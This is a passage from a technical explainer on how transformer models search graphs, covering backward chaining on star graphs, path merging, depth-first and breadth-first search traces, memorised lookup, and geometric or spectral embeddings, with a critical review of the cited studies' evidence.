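Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer on star graphs, using 100,000 graphs for each combination of branch length and number of branches. The model had to name only the first node on the correct branch. When branches had three edges, it solved the task perfectly with two to five branches but failed with ten. When branches had four edges, it never did better than chance.

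The final token's attention shows the backward order most clearly in the successful runs with four and five branches. The token attends to the goal in earlier layers, then to successive edges back towards the start in later ones. One sentence in the paper's main text reverses the order of the layers, but the appendix and the figure caption both give the order described here, and a search that starts at the goal has to follow it.

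The backtracking ratio was well above 1/k in the successful runs with three or more branches. With two branches it was 0.50, matching an even split, and the attention maps showed no clear order.

The failed runs had no discernible pattern either. For branches of four edges, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 with two, three, four, five and ten branches, almost exactly 1/k. Xu and colleagues expect this ratio from BFS, but these models were guessing, so the match doesn't show what a successful parallel search would look like.

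This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the tree model. The order comes from example maps, and no interventions tested whether the attention mattered for the answer. In a branch of three edges, the order also depends on a single intermediate node, such as 25 in the earlier star.

### A ceiling that the layers don't explain

An eight-layer model could climb seven edges at one edge per layer after the first, so the number of layers doesn't explain its failure at four. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers didn't help. Xu and colleagues attribute the limit to training, which doesn't reward the model for finding part of the path. Fine-tuning results from larger models support this. The table shows the longest path each model solved, and for which of the five branch numbers tested (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10) it succeeded at that length.

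| Model | Longest branches learned | Numbers of branches solved at that length |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 3 edges | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 edges | all |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 edges | all |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 edges | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 edges | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 edges | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

A shortage of layers doesn't easily explain the gaps in the last column. Searching backwards over five edges takes the same number of steps with three branches as with four, yet Qwen3-32B solved the task almost perfectly with four and did no better than chance with three. The model seems to have learned the procedure in some training runs but not in others. Models trained on five-edge branches also did better than chance on branches of up to eight edges, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight edges failed to learn the task.

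In another experiment, the small transformer first learned to write out the path back from the goal, and the written steps were then gradually removed. After this training, it could solve graphs with two branches of six edges each without writing anything. Eight layers are evidently enough for that, although the model could also be choosing between the two branches by elimination. With three or more branches, it still got no further than three edges.

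The tree model was easier to train because its data contained paths of many lengths and it learned to write every node of each path. Maltoni and Ferrara observed that their version first learned to predict the nodes nearest the goal and to solve the shortest paths, and only later learned the rest. A star graph with branches of fixed length, where only the first node counts, has no easy cases to learn first.

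### When nodes have several parents

All these graphs suit backward search because each step back leads to only one node. Suppose the hotel gets a second door to W, from G. The query for W's parent now matches two edges, O → W and G → W, and the head may retrieve a mixture of O and G. Either is a correct first step here. But if the second door leads to W from a garage that guests can't reach from the lobby, half of the mixture is a dead end that the model has to discard later. If every node has p parents, the model may have to track up to pˢ nodes after s steps, which is the same problem that forward search has in a tree.

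Undirected edges cause a milder version of this. Xu and colleagues' prompts for language models describe the star graphs as undirected. Each node in the middle of a branch then has two neighbours, so a search backwards from the goal must avoid returning to the node it just left.

Which direction requires less search depends on whether nodes tend to have more children or more parents. If we reverse every edge of a tree and search from a leaf to the old root, searching forward means following a single chain. Finding backward chaining in models trained on trees therefore doesn't show that transformers generally start from the goal. Training the same architecture on reversed trees would be a good way to test whether they do.

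Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a model with four heads per layer on graphs in which every node can reach every other. One head in the first layer copied the goal, one in the second attended to edges one step before the goal, and one in the third attended to edges two steps before it. Other heads linked edges in both directions, so the edge B → C attended to both A → B and C → D. For this model, they reported only attention patterns and did no patching. Saparov and colleagues, who used graphs in which nodes can also have several parents, found a mix of forward and backward steps too.

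In such graphs, grouping nodes by their distance to the goal is more useful than measuring mean attended depth, because a node's parents may have different depths. In a backward search, the attended nodes' distance to the goal should rise from 0 to 1 to 2 over successive steps, even if their depth changes irregularly.

### Telling backward search from direct matching

Backward search and matching to the goal both begin by copying the goal, so the evidence that distinguishes them has to come from later layers, where only backward search requires attending to the intermediate nodes in order. As a further check, if the model searches backwards, two goals with the same parent should lead to the same attention from that parent upwards.

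Unlike direct matching, a backward search should also run out of layers when the goal is far enough away. Accuracy alone is a poor test of this, because the six-layer tree model uses its registers and its rule of thumb to answer correctly well beyond five edges, while the eight-layer star model fails long before seven. A better test is to look for a change in the mechanism at L − 1 edges in a model with L layers, as in the register experiment, and to check whether the change happens at a different distance in models with more or fewer layers.

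Wrong answers can also help reveal a search that runs backwards from the goal. Xu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned language models on longer branches than those used in training and found that many wrong answers lay on the correct branch but too close to the goal. For Qwen2.5-7B, these made up 95% of all errors. The model had been trained on branches of three edges, where the answer is two steps up from the goal. If it still climbs two steps on a branch of four edges, it stops one node short of the answer. A model that compares the goal with the start's children should instead pick the wrong child. The larger models made fewer errors of this kind, and Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because these models learn several strategies at once.

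## Recognising breadth-first and depth-first search

The closest match to BFS inside a single forward pass is path merging, which Saparov and colleagues found in small transformers. In the studies so far, DFS appears only in a model's written output, when it produces one move per forward pass.

### Training graphs without shortcuts

Saparov and colleagues gave their models directed acyclic graphs of up to 41 nodes and asked for the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They generated the graphs in three ways. Placing edges at random gave mostly easy problems. Star graphs allowed longer lookaheads but all had the same regular shape. For the third set, the "balanced distribution", they chose a lookahead L, built a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, and attached other chains of L or L + 1 edges to the start.

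A model could still exploit the structure of a graph built this way, because the start is the only node without a parent and every other node has exactly one. They therefore added a chain leading into the start, and extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. The extra nodes were more likely to connect to nodes that already had many edges, so a model couldn't rely on every node having few edges.

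Accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. A six-layer model trained on random graphs was 93% accurate at lookahead 4 but only 26% at lookahead 5. A model trained on stars did well on balanced graphs but was only 65% accurate on random ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was at least 96% accurate on all three kinds, at every lookahead up to 20. But from lookahead 14 onwards, 41 nodes are only enough for two full-length branches, so the hardest problems can be solved by elimination.

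### How the sets double

A chain of nine nodes, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I, shows how the sets in path merging grow. At first, each node's set contains only its child. In every round, each node reads the set stored at the furthest node in its own set and adds those nodes to its set.

| Round | A reads from | A now stores | Nodes stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | – | B | 1 |
| First merge | B | B, C | 2 |
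| Second merge | C | B, C, D, E | 4 |
| Third merge | E | B to I | 8 |

The third merge can add four nodes at once because E has also been merging and already stores F, G, H and I. After t merges, a node can reach up to 2ᵗ edges ahead.

### Extracting the computation

Saparov and colleagues didn't start from a list of candidate procedures and look for the best fit. For each input, they reconstructed the attention steps behind the model's answer:

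1. In the last layer, they changed each of the final token's attention weights to zero or to the largest weight in its row. If this clearly lowered the score of the model's answer, they marked the weight as important.
2. In the earlier layers, they made the same changes and marked every weight that affected the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
3. For each important weight, they replaced one node name at a time with an unused name and removed the position information of one token at a time. This showed which parts of the input the weight depended on.
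4. They connected the steps from the first layer to the last. A step stayed in only if earlier steps could have delivered the information it depended on, and if it led to the answer.

They then kept only the steps that merged two sets or copied from a node reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an example as explained by path merging if every node on the correct path was linked to the final token by an unbroken series of merges.

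This method is far more thorough than an attention depth profile, but it is practical only for small models. A six-layer model has 98,304 attention weights for a 128-token input, and the third step repeats the test for many parts of the input.

### What "explained by path merging" means

For the model trained on balanced graphs, path merging explained 92 to 99% of examples, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained model, it explained at most 5%, so the method doesn't find merges everywhere. Comparing these shares with accuracy is less reassuring. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share explained, both in percent.

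| Training graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93 / 97 | 26 / 88 | 40 / 59 | 52 / 67 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 97 | 98 / 92 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 50 / 84 |

At lookahead 19, the model in the last row does no better than guessing between two branches, yet path merging "explains" 84% of the examples. The model trained on random graphs gets about three quarters of the problems wrong at lookahead 5, and path merging explains 88% of them. A high share therefore shows that merges occur along the path and influence the answer, but not that they are enough to produce the correct one. These models may complete the merges and still fail to identify which child of the start node to choose.

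The criterion also covers only nodes on the correct path. Saparov and colleagues conclude that the model searches from every node in parallel, but the evidence is much stronger for the path than for the rest of the graph. They acknowledge that the model may use other procedures or rules of thumb alongside merging.

In the model trained on all lookaheads, 69 to 86% of merges joined the largest sets available in that layer, so even a successful model doesn't always double its reach as in the chain above.

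### The direction of the merges

Saparov and colleagues counted the merges between nodes on the correct path in 100 graphs with lookahead 9 to find out whether the nodes store their descendants or their ancestors.

In layers 1 and 2 of the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, each node mostly copied from the node one step closer to the start. In layer 3, it copied from two steps closer, and in layer 4 from four steps closer. If every copy succeeds, a node holds information about one ancestor after the first layer, then two, four and eight after the next three, as in the chain above but in reverse.

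Saparov and colleagues describe this as searching backwards from the goal. It is quite different from what deduction heads do in the six-layer tree model, where the final token follows the edges up from the goal. In path merging, all the nodes on the path collect their ancestors at the same time, so the final token need not attend to the goal first.

In the second model, trained on lookaheads up to 12, most merges ran backwards in layers 1 and 4 and forwards in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights. But the two models also had different training data, and we can't separate the two causes with one run of each. In an attention map, a change of direction between layers doesn't necessarily mean a change of procedure.

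### Is path merging a form of BFS?

Like BFS, path merging explores all branches at once, covers a growing radius and never backtracks. Calling it "parallel BFS" is reasonable if we only mean that the model doesn't commit to one branch.

But path merging builds a set for every node, including nodes that the start can't reach, while BFS searches from a single start. The sets also don't grow one level at a time, as a BFS frontier does. In the chain above, A's set gains the node at depth 2, then those at depths 3 and 4 together, then those at depths 5 to 8.

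These differences suggest two tests. The first is to change the start while keeping the graph the same. In BFS, the information stored at the node tokens should change, because each node records whether the search has reached it from the start. In path merging, the sets should stay the same, and only the last steps, which use the start and the goal to choose an answer, should change.

The second test measures the graph distance between a token's node and the node it attends to. In path merging, this distance grows over the layers. In a level-by-level BFS, each node's token could attend to its parents in every layer and copy a mark that means "reached from the start". The attention pattern would then stay the same across layers while the mark spread through the graph. A linear probe for the mark would then be more useful than an attention plot, since it should succeed first for nodes at depth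 1, then at depth 2, and so on.

### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues also trained eight-layer models on graphs of different maximum sizes, from 8 to 50 nodes, with 14 runs for each size. As the graphs grew, fewer runs reached 99.5% accuracy within 236 million examples, until almost none did. Eight layers of merging could cover paths much longer than 50 edges, so the models had enough layers for these distances but didn't learn to use them.

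Making the models bigger didn't solve the problem. In tests on graphs of up to 31 nodes, using models with 0.9 to 60.4 million non-embedding parameters, the larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training the models needed to solve the task. Decoder-only models with rotary position embeddings, a common design in current language models, had similar trouble.

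The conclusion that scale won't produce robust search still extrapolates far beyond this test. Llama-3.1-8B has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and Saparov and colleagues accept that search might emerge at much larger sizes. The language models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned did learn longer branches than the small transformer, but they had also been pretrained on text, so size may not be the reason.

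### Why DFS doesn't fit into one pass

Xu and colleagues pointed out that on a star graph with k branches of m edges, DFS may have to visit k × m nodes one after another. If DFS also has to walk back up each failed branch, it makes (2k − 1) × m moves. BFS needs m steps, one for each level, and path merging needs about log₂ m merges after reading the edges.

| Branches | Edges per branch | DFS, new nodes | DFS, with walking back | BFS | Path merging |
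|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 95 | 5 | 3 |

These are worst cases. If the goal is equally likely to be on any branch, DFS visits m × (k + 1) / 2 new nodes on average, which is nine for five branches of three edges.

The eight-layer star model from Xu and colleagues perfectly solved graphs with five branches of three edges. Depth-first search (DFS) could need 12 visits on these graphs, even if it settled the last branch by elimination, so a DFS that visits one node per layer can't explain the result. This is stronger evidence against such a search than the three-branch case, where six visits would fit within the eight layers.

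Running out of layers would also leave a recognisable pattern of errors. Suppose an eight-layer model uses its first layer to store the edges and the other seven to make one move each. If it can check only two of five branches completely and has to guess among the other three, its accuracy would be 2/5 + (3/5 × 1/3), or 60%. It would be much more accurate when the correct branch is one it tries first, perhaps one listed early in the prompt. When average accuracy falls between chance and 100%, breaking it down by the position of the correct branch could therefore reveal this pattern.

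### Moving DFS into the text

Saparov and colleagues also trained models to write out a DFS, one move per forward pass. The input was the graph and the list of nodes visited so far, and any next node that a valid DFS could visit counted as correct. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, which fits the idea that writing out the steps removes the need for more layers. But learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

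The traces list only newly visited nodes. In the hotel, the trace runs lobby, O, W, Q, G, so the model has to get from Q back to the lobby and down to G in one forward pass. Models trained on random graphs rarely saw long jumps back and learned them poorly. Inserting padding at random places in the list of visited nodes fixed this, but the models still had difficulty with larger graphs.

They also tried splitting each step in two. The model first selected a visited node with an unvisited child, then named that child. This allows any search order, including BFS and DFS. On large graphs, models did well at selecting the node but poorly at naming the child, even though naming a child seems the simpler task.

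### The number of layers a written DFS needs

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single layer is poorly suited to even a small part of DFS, naming a node's only child. If the prompt writes each edge as a parent followed by a child, the child's token doesn't yet contain the parent, because no earlier layer has copied it there. So the final token would have to take in a summary of all the edges from which it could still pick out the right one.

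The proof shows that this summary must keep about one bit per edge. The size of a layer, meaning the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision per number, must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of edges. A dense graph of N nodes has on the order of N² edges. In the proof's examples, a graph with 100 nodes has 1,089 edges, and one with 200 nodes has 4,356.

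With two layers, a size of order N log N is enough for a complete DFS. Size here doesn't mean the number of parameters, which grows with N² in both cases. The advantage also depends on the graph being dense. A tree of N nodes has only N − 1 edges, which makes the lower bound of order N, so the proof doesn't show that two layers are better on the trees and stars used in most experiments.

In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies the preceding token, so each child's token also stores its parent and each written move also stores the node it came from. In the second layer, one head adds points to the children of the current node and subtracts points from every node already written. The other head attends to earlier moves into and out of the current node. The contributions from moving to a child and back cancel, which leaves the parent with fewer points than the first head gives a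 child.

Suppose an unvisited child gets two points and the parent gets one. With M as the goal in the hotel, the scores are:

| Written so far | Scores | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| lobby, O, W, O | Q 2, lobby 1, W 0 | Q |
| lobby, O, W, O, Q, O | lobby 1, W 0, Q 0 | lobby |
| lobby, O, W, O, Q, O, lobby | G 2, O 0 | G |

If a trained model works like this, its attention within one pass should go to the edges that leave the current node and to the nodes already written. The DFS order would show up only from one pass to the next, and attention wouldn't move from shallow to deep nodes over the layers. The exact attention weights may look different in a real language model, because the second layer of the construction uses linear attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1.

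### Looking ahead before each move

More layers allow the model to look ahead before it moves. In the k-layer construction, the model first checks whether the goal lies within a fixed distance of any unvisited child. If so, it moves to such a child; otherwise, it follows the ordinary DFS rule. The first layer stores the edges, the second collects neighbours, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the search radius, and the last selects the move. This gives Ma and Sojoudi's lookahead of 1 + 2^(k−3).

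| Layers | Lookahead | Largest distance from the child to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 33 | 32 |

The construction therefore combines something like path merging within each pass with DFS from one pass to the next. On a star whose branches are no longer than the lookahead, it picks the right branch immediately and never backtracks. Its transcript would then look the same as that of a model that had searched backwards from the goal before writing anything. Researchers can see DFS in a transcript only if the graph extends beyond the model's lookahead.

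### Possible weights and learned weights

Ma and Sojoudi proved that weights for this kind of lookahead exist, but didn't show that training finds them. In their construction, an eight-layer transformer can look 33 edges ahead, while the eight-layer star model from Xu and colleagues learned to look three edges ahead. The two aren't fully comparable, since the construction has no causal mask and more than one head per layer, but the gap shows that we can infer little about a trained model from such a proof.

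Ma and Sojoudi prove that the two-layer model can learn to choose valid moves on graphs it has never seen. They fixed the first layer and much of the second, and trained only the matrices that determine where the second layer attends. All training traces came from one graph shape with shuffled node names. In an experiment with 16 nodes, they tested the model on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, and with enough training it chose a valid move in all of them.

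The result also depends on the starting weights, which Ma and Sojoudi set so that the two heads slightly preferred matching nodes. If all the starting weights are equal, the backtracking head may never become active, depending on a technical convention for the gradient. The proof therefore shows that DFS can be learned under favourable conditions, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

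*Internal Tree Search Execution in Transformers* (2026) shows by construction that transformers with softmax attention can also run greedy search and a DFS that tries branches in order of reward. It gives bounds on how many examples are enough in principle to learn such a policy. Like the lookahead proof, these results don't establish what a trained language model does.

### Learning from BFS and DFS traces

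If a model learns BFS traces more easily than DFS traces, the way the traces are written may be why. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, trained the same four-layer transformer on 50,000 traces of each kind, using random trees with 20 nodes. It learned BFS quickly but spent much longer at low accuracy with DFS.

The BFS traces included the queue of nodes to visit next, so the model could read its next move from recent text. For DFS, the model had to determine whether it had already visited every child of the current node, and the evidence was scattered across the whole trace. If the model retrieves each visited child correctly with probability r, independently of the others, it checks all k children correctly with probability rᵏ. With r = 0.99, that probability is 96% for four children but 53% for 64.

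Phua and colleagues then listed the visited children next to each decision, which made DFS about as easy to learn as BFS. Most of the difference in difficulty therefore came from having to keep track of visited children. DFS could still be learned without the list, so their claim that it "fails" is too strong. On trees with one root and 64 children, training without the list reached 99% accuracy after about 20 passes through the training data, compared with fewer than 10 with the list. The list also increased the length of a trace from 455 to 7,402 tokens.

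In their main experiments, on logic puzzles and other problems that require backtracking, models trained on full traces had a further difficulty. They made different decisions in the same search state depending on the history that led to it, although the correct decision was the same. Blocking attention to earlier decisions removed this dependence, because the models could then base each decision only on the problem and the current state.

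This suggests a test for written DFS. In the hotel, a model exploring O's branch can visit W then Q, or Q then W, before returning to the lobby. Both orders leave the same rooms unvisited, so a model that follows the DFS rule should give G the same score either way. If the scores differ a lot, the model is partly relying on the order in which it visited the rooms, even if the transcript looks like a perfect DFS.

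### DFS learned from rewards

The training traces in these studies already contain a search, so a model that reproduces DFS may just be copying them. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) trained a model without such traces. The model had to find a goal in a hidden tree, seeing only the current node and whether it was an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It could move to a child or back to the parent, and was rewarded only for reaching the goal.

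The trained model ran a depth-first search that tried children in random order. One attention head retrieved the moves already made from the current node and lowered their scores. Another raised the score of moving up after a wrong leaf and lowered it at inner nodes. Once the model had tried every child of an inner node, the downward moves all had such low scores that moving up scored highest, even though the second head had lowered its score.

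Training on one-level trees taught the model to avoid repeats and to go back up from wrong leaves, but it failed on deeper trees because it often didn't go back up from an inner node after trying all its children. Further training on two-level trees corrected this, and the model then worked on deeper trees too. Yang and colleagues tested it on trees of up to four levels in simulations with three children per node. When some branches were more likely to contain the goal and quicker success was rewarded more, the model learned to try the likelier branches first.

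However, the rules of the task allowed almost nothing but DFS. Repeating a move from the same node ended the episode. In the hotel, BFS would go from the lobby to O, back to the lobby, to G, back to the lobby and then to O again, which would end the episode. Leaving a branch before exploring all of it was also risky, because the model could never return. The experiment therefore shows that a simplified transformer can discover DFS from rewards alone, but not that transformers prefer DFS to BFS when both are available.

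### Search trees in written reasoning

Large language models often write down several options and their consequences before they answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a 4-by-9 board. They used GPT-5 to convert each of 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into a tree of the moves it considered, and checked this method against trees that people had extracted by hand.

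The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models, counting both players' moves, compared with four to six for people in an earlier study. That study inferred human search from behaviour, so the comparison is only approximate. Models that considered more first moves won more often (β = 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth made no significant difference after accounting for breadth (β = −0.015, p = 0.82).

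Breadth here means the number of first moves a model considers. BFS and DFS differ in the order in which they visit nodes, and both can produce the same finished tree, so breadth in this sense is not evidence for BFS. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record when each move appears in the trace and check whether the model compares all the first moves before it considers any replies.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the written search affects the chosen move. They compared a model of the decision that used the whole tree with one that used only the position after each first move. The second model predicted every language model's choices better. It alone was right in 1,236 turns, while the whole-tree model alone was right in 512.

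The researchers then removed parts of the reasoning from three models' traces and let the models choose again. When they removed the final decision and the whole branch about the chosen move, the models changed their choice in 32 to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the first move, this rate fell to between 2.5 and 4.5%. Also restoring the paragraphs deeper in the branch lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

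This is good evidence that the models don't need most of the deeper text when they choose a move, but weaker evidence that they never used it. A paragraph about the first move may already state a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead, such as "this move is safe". Removing the deeper paragraphs would then leave that conclusion in place. Editing the conclusion as well, or stopping the model before it writes one, would be a stricter test.

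## Recognising direct matching to the goal

People often say a model is "pattern matching" when it seems to pick the next node without tracing a path. The phrase covers at least three mechanisms. A model can match the goal's name to another occurrence in the prompt, retrieve a memorised fact that a certain neighbour leads to the goal, or compare learned vectors that are close together for connected nodes. All three use the goal directly, but they fail in different cases.

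| Mechanism | Where the answer comes from | Likely attention | Change that should break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name recognition | Another mention of the goal in the prompt | To copies of the goal's name | Mentioning an unreachable goal just as prominently |
| Memorised lookup | A fact about this goal in the weights | To the goal in the question, and little else | Asking for a route that training never covered |
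| Embedding comparison | Vectors that reflect distances in the graph | To the goal and the candidates, or to their edges | Replacing the vectors with ones unrelated to the graph |

### Finding the goal's name in the prompt

*Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) tested how well language models predict the length of the shortest path between two nodes. In one condition, the prompt listed a neighbourhood reaching two edges out. The study suggests that the model can simply "find" a target that close, because the prompt already names it. This is plausible, but the evidence is behavioural (the error in the predicted lengths) and doesn't show what the model attended to.

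An attention head can recognise matching names in the first layer, because it needs only the identities of two tokens to link them. Name matching is therefore a likely cause of early attention to the goal, whatever the model does next.

Name recognition alone can't solve the star task, because finding 16 in the edge 25 → 16 doesn't show which first step leads there.

### Looking up which neighbour leads to the goal

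*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied memorised lookup in transformers, each trained on paths through one fixed directed graph. The graphs had 100 to 500 nodes, and the prompt never described them. Each training sequence gave a start, a goal and a path between them. In the test, the model received a new start-goal pair and had to write the path.

An ideal procedure would use two tables. The adjacency table records which nodes each node has an edge to, and the reachability table records which nodes can reach each goal. The next node must satisfy both. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with one layer and one head, which scores each possible next node k as

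score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(goal, k)

The feedforward part supplies M, which comes to hold the adjacency table. The attention part attends only to the goal and supplies V, which comes to hold reachability. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

V contains only what the training paths show directly. A node counts as leading to a goal if it appeared after the start on a training path to that goal. Suppose the hotel has two more rooms, with an edge from W to J and another from J to L, and training covered the paths lobby → O → W, lobby → G → V and W → J → L. If every recorded fact is worth one point, these are the scores for the first step from the lobby:

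| Goal | O | G | W | J | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For W, the model correctly chooses O. For L, four rooms tie, and O has no advantage over G, although the training data contain both halves of the route. To favour O, the model would have to combine "O leads to W" with "W leads to L", which neither table does.

The training signal doesn't fill the gap. For a goal t and a next node k, the gradient of the loss with respect to V(t, k) is

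−(number of times k came next when the goal was t) + Σᵢ N(i, t) × p(k | i, t)

where N(i, t) counts how often the model had to predict a next node from node i with goal t, and p is the probability it gave to k. If k never came next on a path to t, the first term is zero and the second is positive, so training keeps lowering V(t, k). It does so whether k can't reach t or can reach it by a route that no training path covered. Wang and colleagues point out that learning the missing connection would even increase the training loss, because it would move the predictions away from the observed frequencies.

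Experiments with ordinary transformers support most of this analysis. When models with one layer and one head predicted the next node, almost all their attention went to the goal token, most clearly on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes. On the 100-node graph, the large entries in the extracted adjacency table matched the real edges. For reachability, pairs connected only by unobserved routes had about the same average weight as pairs with no route. Accuracy was usually much lower when the model had to join several pieces of training paths, and increasing the model to six layers with six heads didn't solve this.

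The failures also show what limits a lookup. With vectors of size 120, accuracy fell as the graphs grew, and extra layers helped slightly at most. A lookup fails when memory runs out or when the fact it needs was never stored, whereas a search would be more likely to run out of layers as the distance increases.

### Turning many steps into one comparison

On memorised path-star graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that models do generalise to new routes, because nodes on the same branch get similar embeddings. They contrast two ways of storing an edge between nodes u and v, where e(u) is the embedding of u:

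- associative memory: score(u, v) = e(u)ᵀ W e(v)
- geometric memory: score(u, v) = e(u) · e(v)

In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and the matrix W is a table of edges, so a model would need a chain of lookups to find the first node of a ten-edge branch from its last node. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves reflect the graph, so the model doesn't need an edge table and can find the first node by comparing the goal with the start node's children, however long the branch is.

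The model links distant nodes during training. In the two-layer model that Noroozizadeh and colleagues analyse, each update multiplies the embeddings by a matrix that depends on the graph. A simplified version uses the branch 8 → 25 → 16 from the earlier star, without the start node. Each node begins with a vector orthogonal to all the others, and in each update it adds half of each neighbour's vector to its own.

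| Updates | Cosine similarity of 8 and 16 | Cosine similarity of 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |

Each update uses only single edges, but the embeddings of 8 and 16 become similar because both keep gaining parts of 25's embedding. After t updates, the embeddings are (I + A/2)ᵗ times the original ones, where A is the adjacency matrix. Expanding this product gives powers of A up to Aᵗ, and A to the power ℓ links nodes ℓ edges apart. Repeated training on single edges therefore links nodes several edges apart, which a search would otherwise have to do when the model answers. Real training is more complicated, partly because the start node is adjacent to every branch and the loss also pushes the embeddings of unconnected nodes apart.

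Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that, in wide models trained on tiny graphs, associative memory formed within two updates, while geometric memory took about 100. Models trained only on edges already had the geometry, and later training on first steps alone gave high accuracy on unseen branches. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the path-finding task, which suggests that success depends on the embeddings being able to change during training.

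It is unclear why training favours the geometry. The models had enough capacity for the associative table, which was also easier to find and about as compact on these graphs. The two-layer analysis partly explains this, because a two-layer model tends to keep the broad structure of the graph and discard the fine detail. But that model can't store an ordinary associative table, so the analysis doesn't explain why larger models learn the geometry rather than the table.

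Researchers can recognise geometric memory by comparing the embeddings before giving the model any prompt. Attention helps little because the prompt names only the goal, so the model has to attend to it. The same ability appeared in Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention. But measuring only how close the embeddings are can miss some geometries. In some models, neighbouring nodes have very different vectors while nodes two edges apart have similar ones, and a probe may be needed to recover the larger structure.

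### Why one memorised graph allows new routes and another doesn't

The models in *ALPINE* failed to join training paths, but models with geometric memory connected nodes that had never appeared on the same training path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues discuss what appears to be the *ALPINE* result and suspect the models failed because they were trained only on paths and not on separate edges.

This can't be the whole explanation. In a ten-node experiment with the simplified model, Wang and colleagues included every edge as its own path, and the weights still contained only observed reachability. But that model kept each node's embedding fixed and separate from all others, so a geometry couldn't form. The ordinary models could adjust their embeddings, but they still had trouble.

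The direction of the edges may matter more. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained their models to recall edges in both directions, which proved critical on large path-star graphs, while the paths in *ALPINE* ran only forwards. The graphs also differed in shape, but adding reversed edges to the *ALPINE* training data would directly test whether direction explains the results. Until that is tested, success on new routes through a memorised graph is consistent with a learned geometry, but failure doesn't show that transformers can't form one.

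### Building a map from the prompt

Comparing embeddings can also work on graphs that weren't in the training data, if the model builds the embeddings from the edge list. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) report evidence for this in *Spectral Journey*. They trained small transformers on about a million examples to write shortest paths through undirected graphs of three to ten nodes, and tested them only on graphs outside the training set, with shuffled edges and new node labels. A two-layer model reached 99.42% accuracy, but one-layer models couldn't learn the task.

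Each edge in the prompt ended with a marker token. Cohen and colleagues found that, after the first layer, the distances between the vectors at these markers resembled those in a spectral embedding, which positions the nodes of a graph using eigenvectors of its Laplacian. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where D gives the number of neighbours of each node and A records which nodes are neighbours. They used a normalised version for the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two of these nodes are neighbours if their edges share an endpoint.

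The hotel is a convenient example if we treat its edges as undirected. The first useful eigenvector gives these values, up to a change of sign:

| Edge | Value |
|---|---|
| lobby–O | 0.32 |
| O–W and O–Q | 0.45 each |
| lobby–G | −0.32 |
| G–V and G–M | −0.45 each |

The first step from the lobby towards W follows the lobby edge whose value is closest to that of W's edge, O–W. The edge to O is 0.12 away (0.123 before rounding) and the edge to G is 0.77 away, so the next room is O. Cohen and colleagues turned this rule into an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation, which repeats the comparison at every node. At O, the comparison can't distinguish between W and Q because O–W and O–Q have the same value, so choosing between them requires further eigenvectors.

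Attention in the second layer fits this procedure. In the four-head model, one head gave edges at the current node an average normalised weight of 0.75, compared with 0.029 for other edges. Another gave edges at the goal 0.868, compared with 0.036. The preferences were much weaker in the two-head model, where edges at the current node and the goal received 2.9 and 1.9 times the weight of other edges. Cohen and colleagues selected the heads by inspecting attention maps and measured their attention on paths of at least four nodes.

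The spectral interpretation is plausible but not established. In the four-head model, the distances between vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the spectral distances, but an embedding that recorded only distance in edges would probably correlate well too. Path merging might also produce a high correlation, because nearby nodes would store overlapping sets and so could have similar vectors.

The algorithm's accuracy of 99.32% is also less informative than it looks. The model and the algorithm are each right over 99% of the time, and their exact accuracies guarantee that both are right on at least 98.7% of the examples, however differently they work. Failures on the same graphs would be stronger evidence that they work alike. The comparison may also favour the algorithm, because it used one eigenvector for about 80% of graphs and more for the rest, apparently adding them until it found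 the path.

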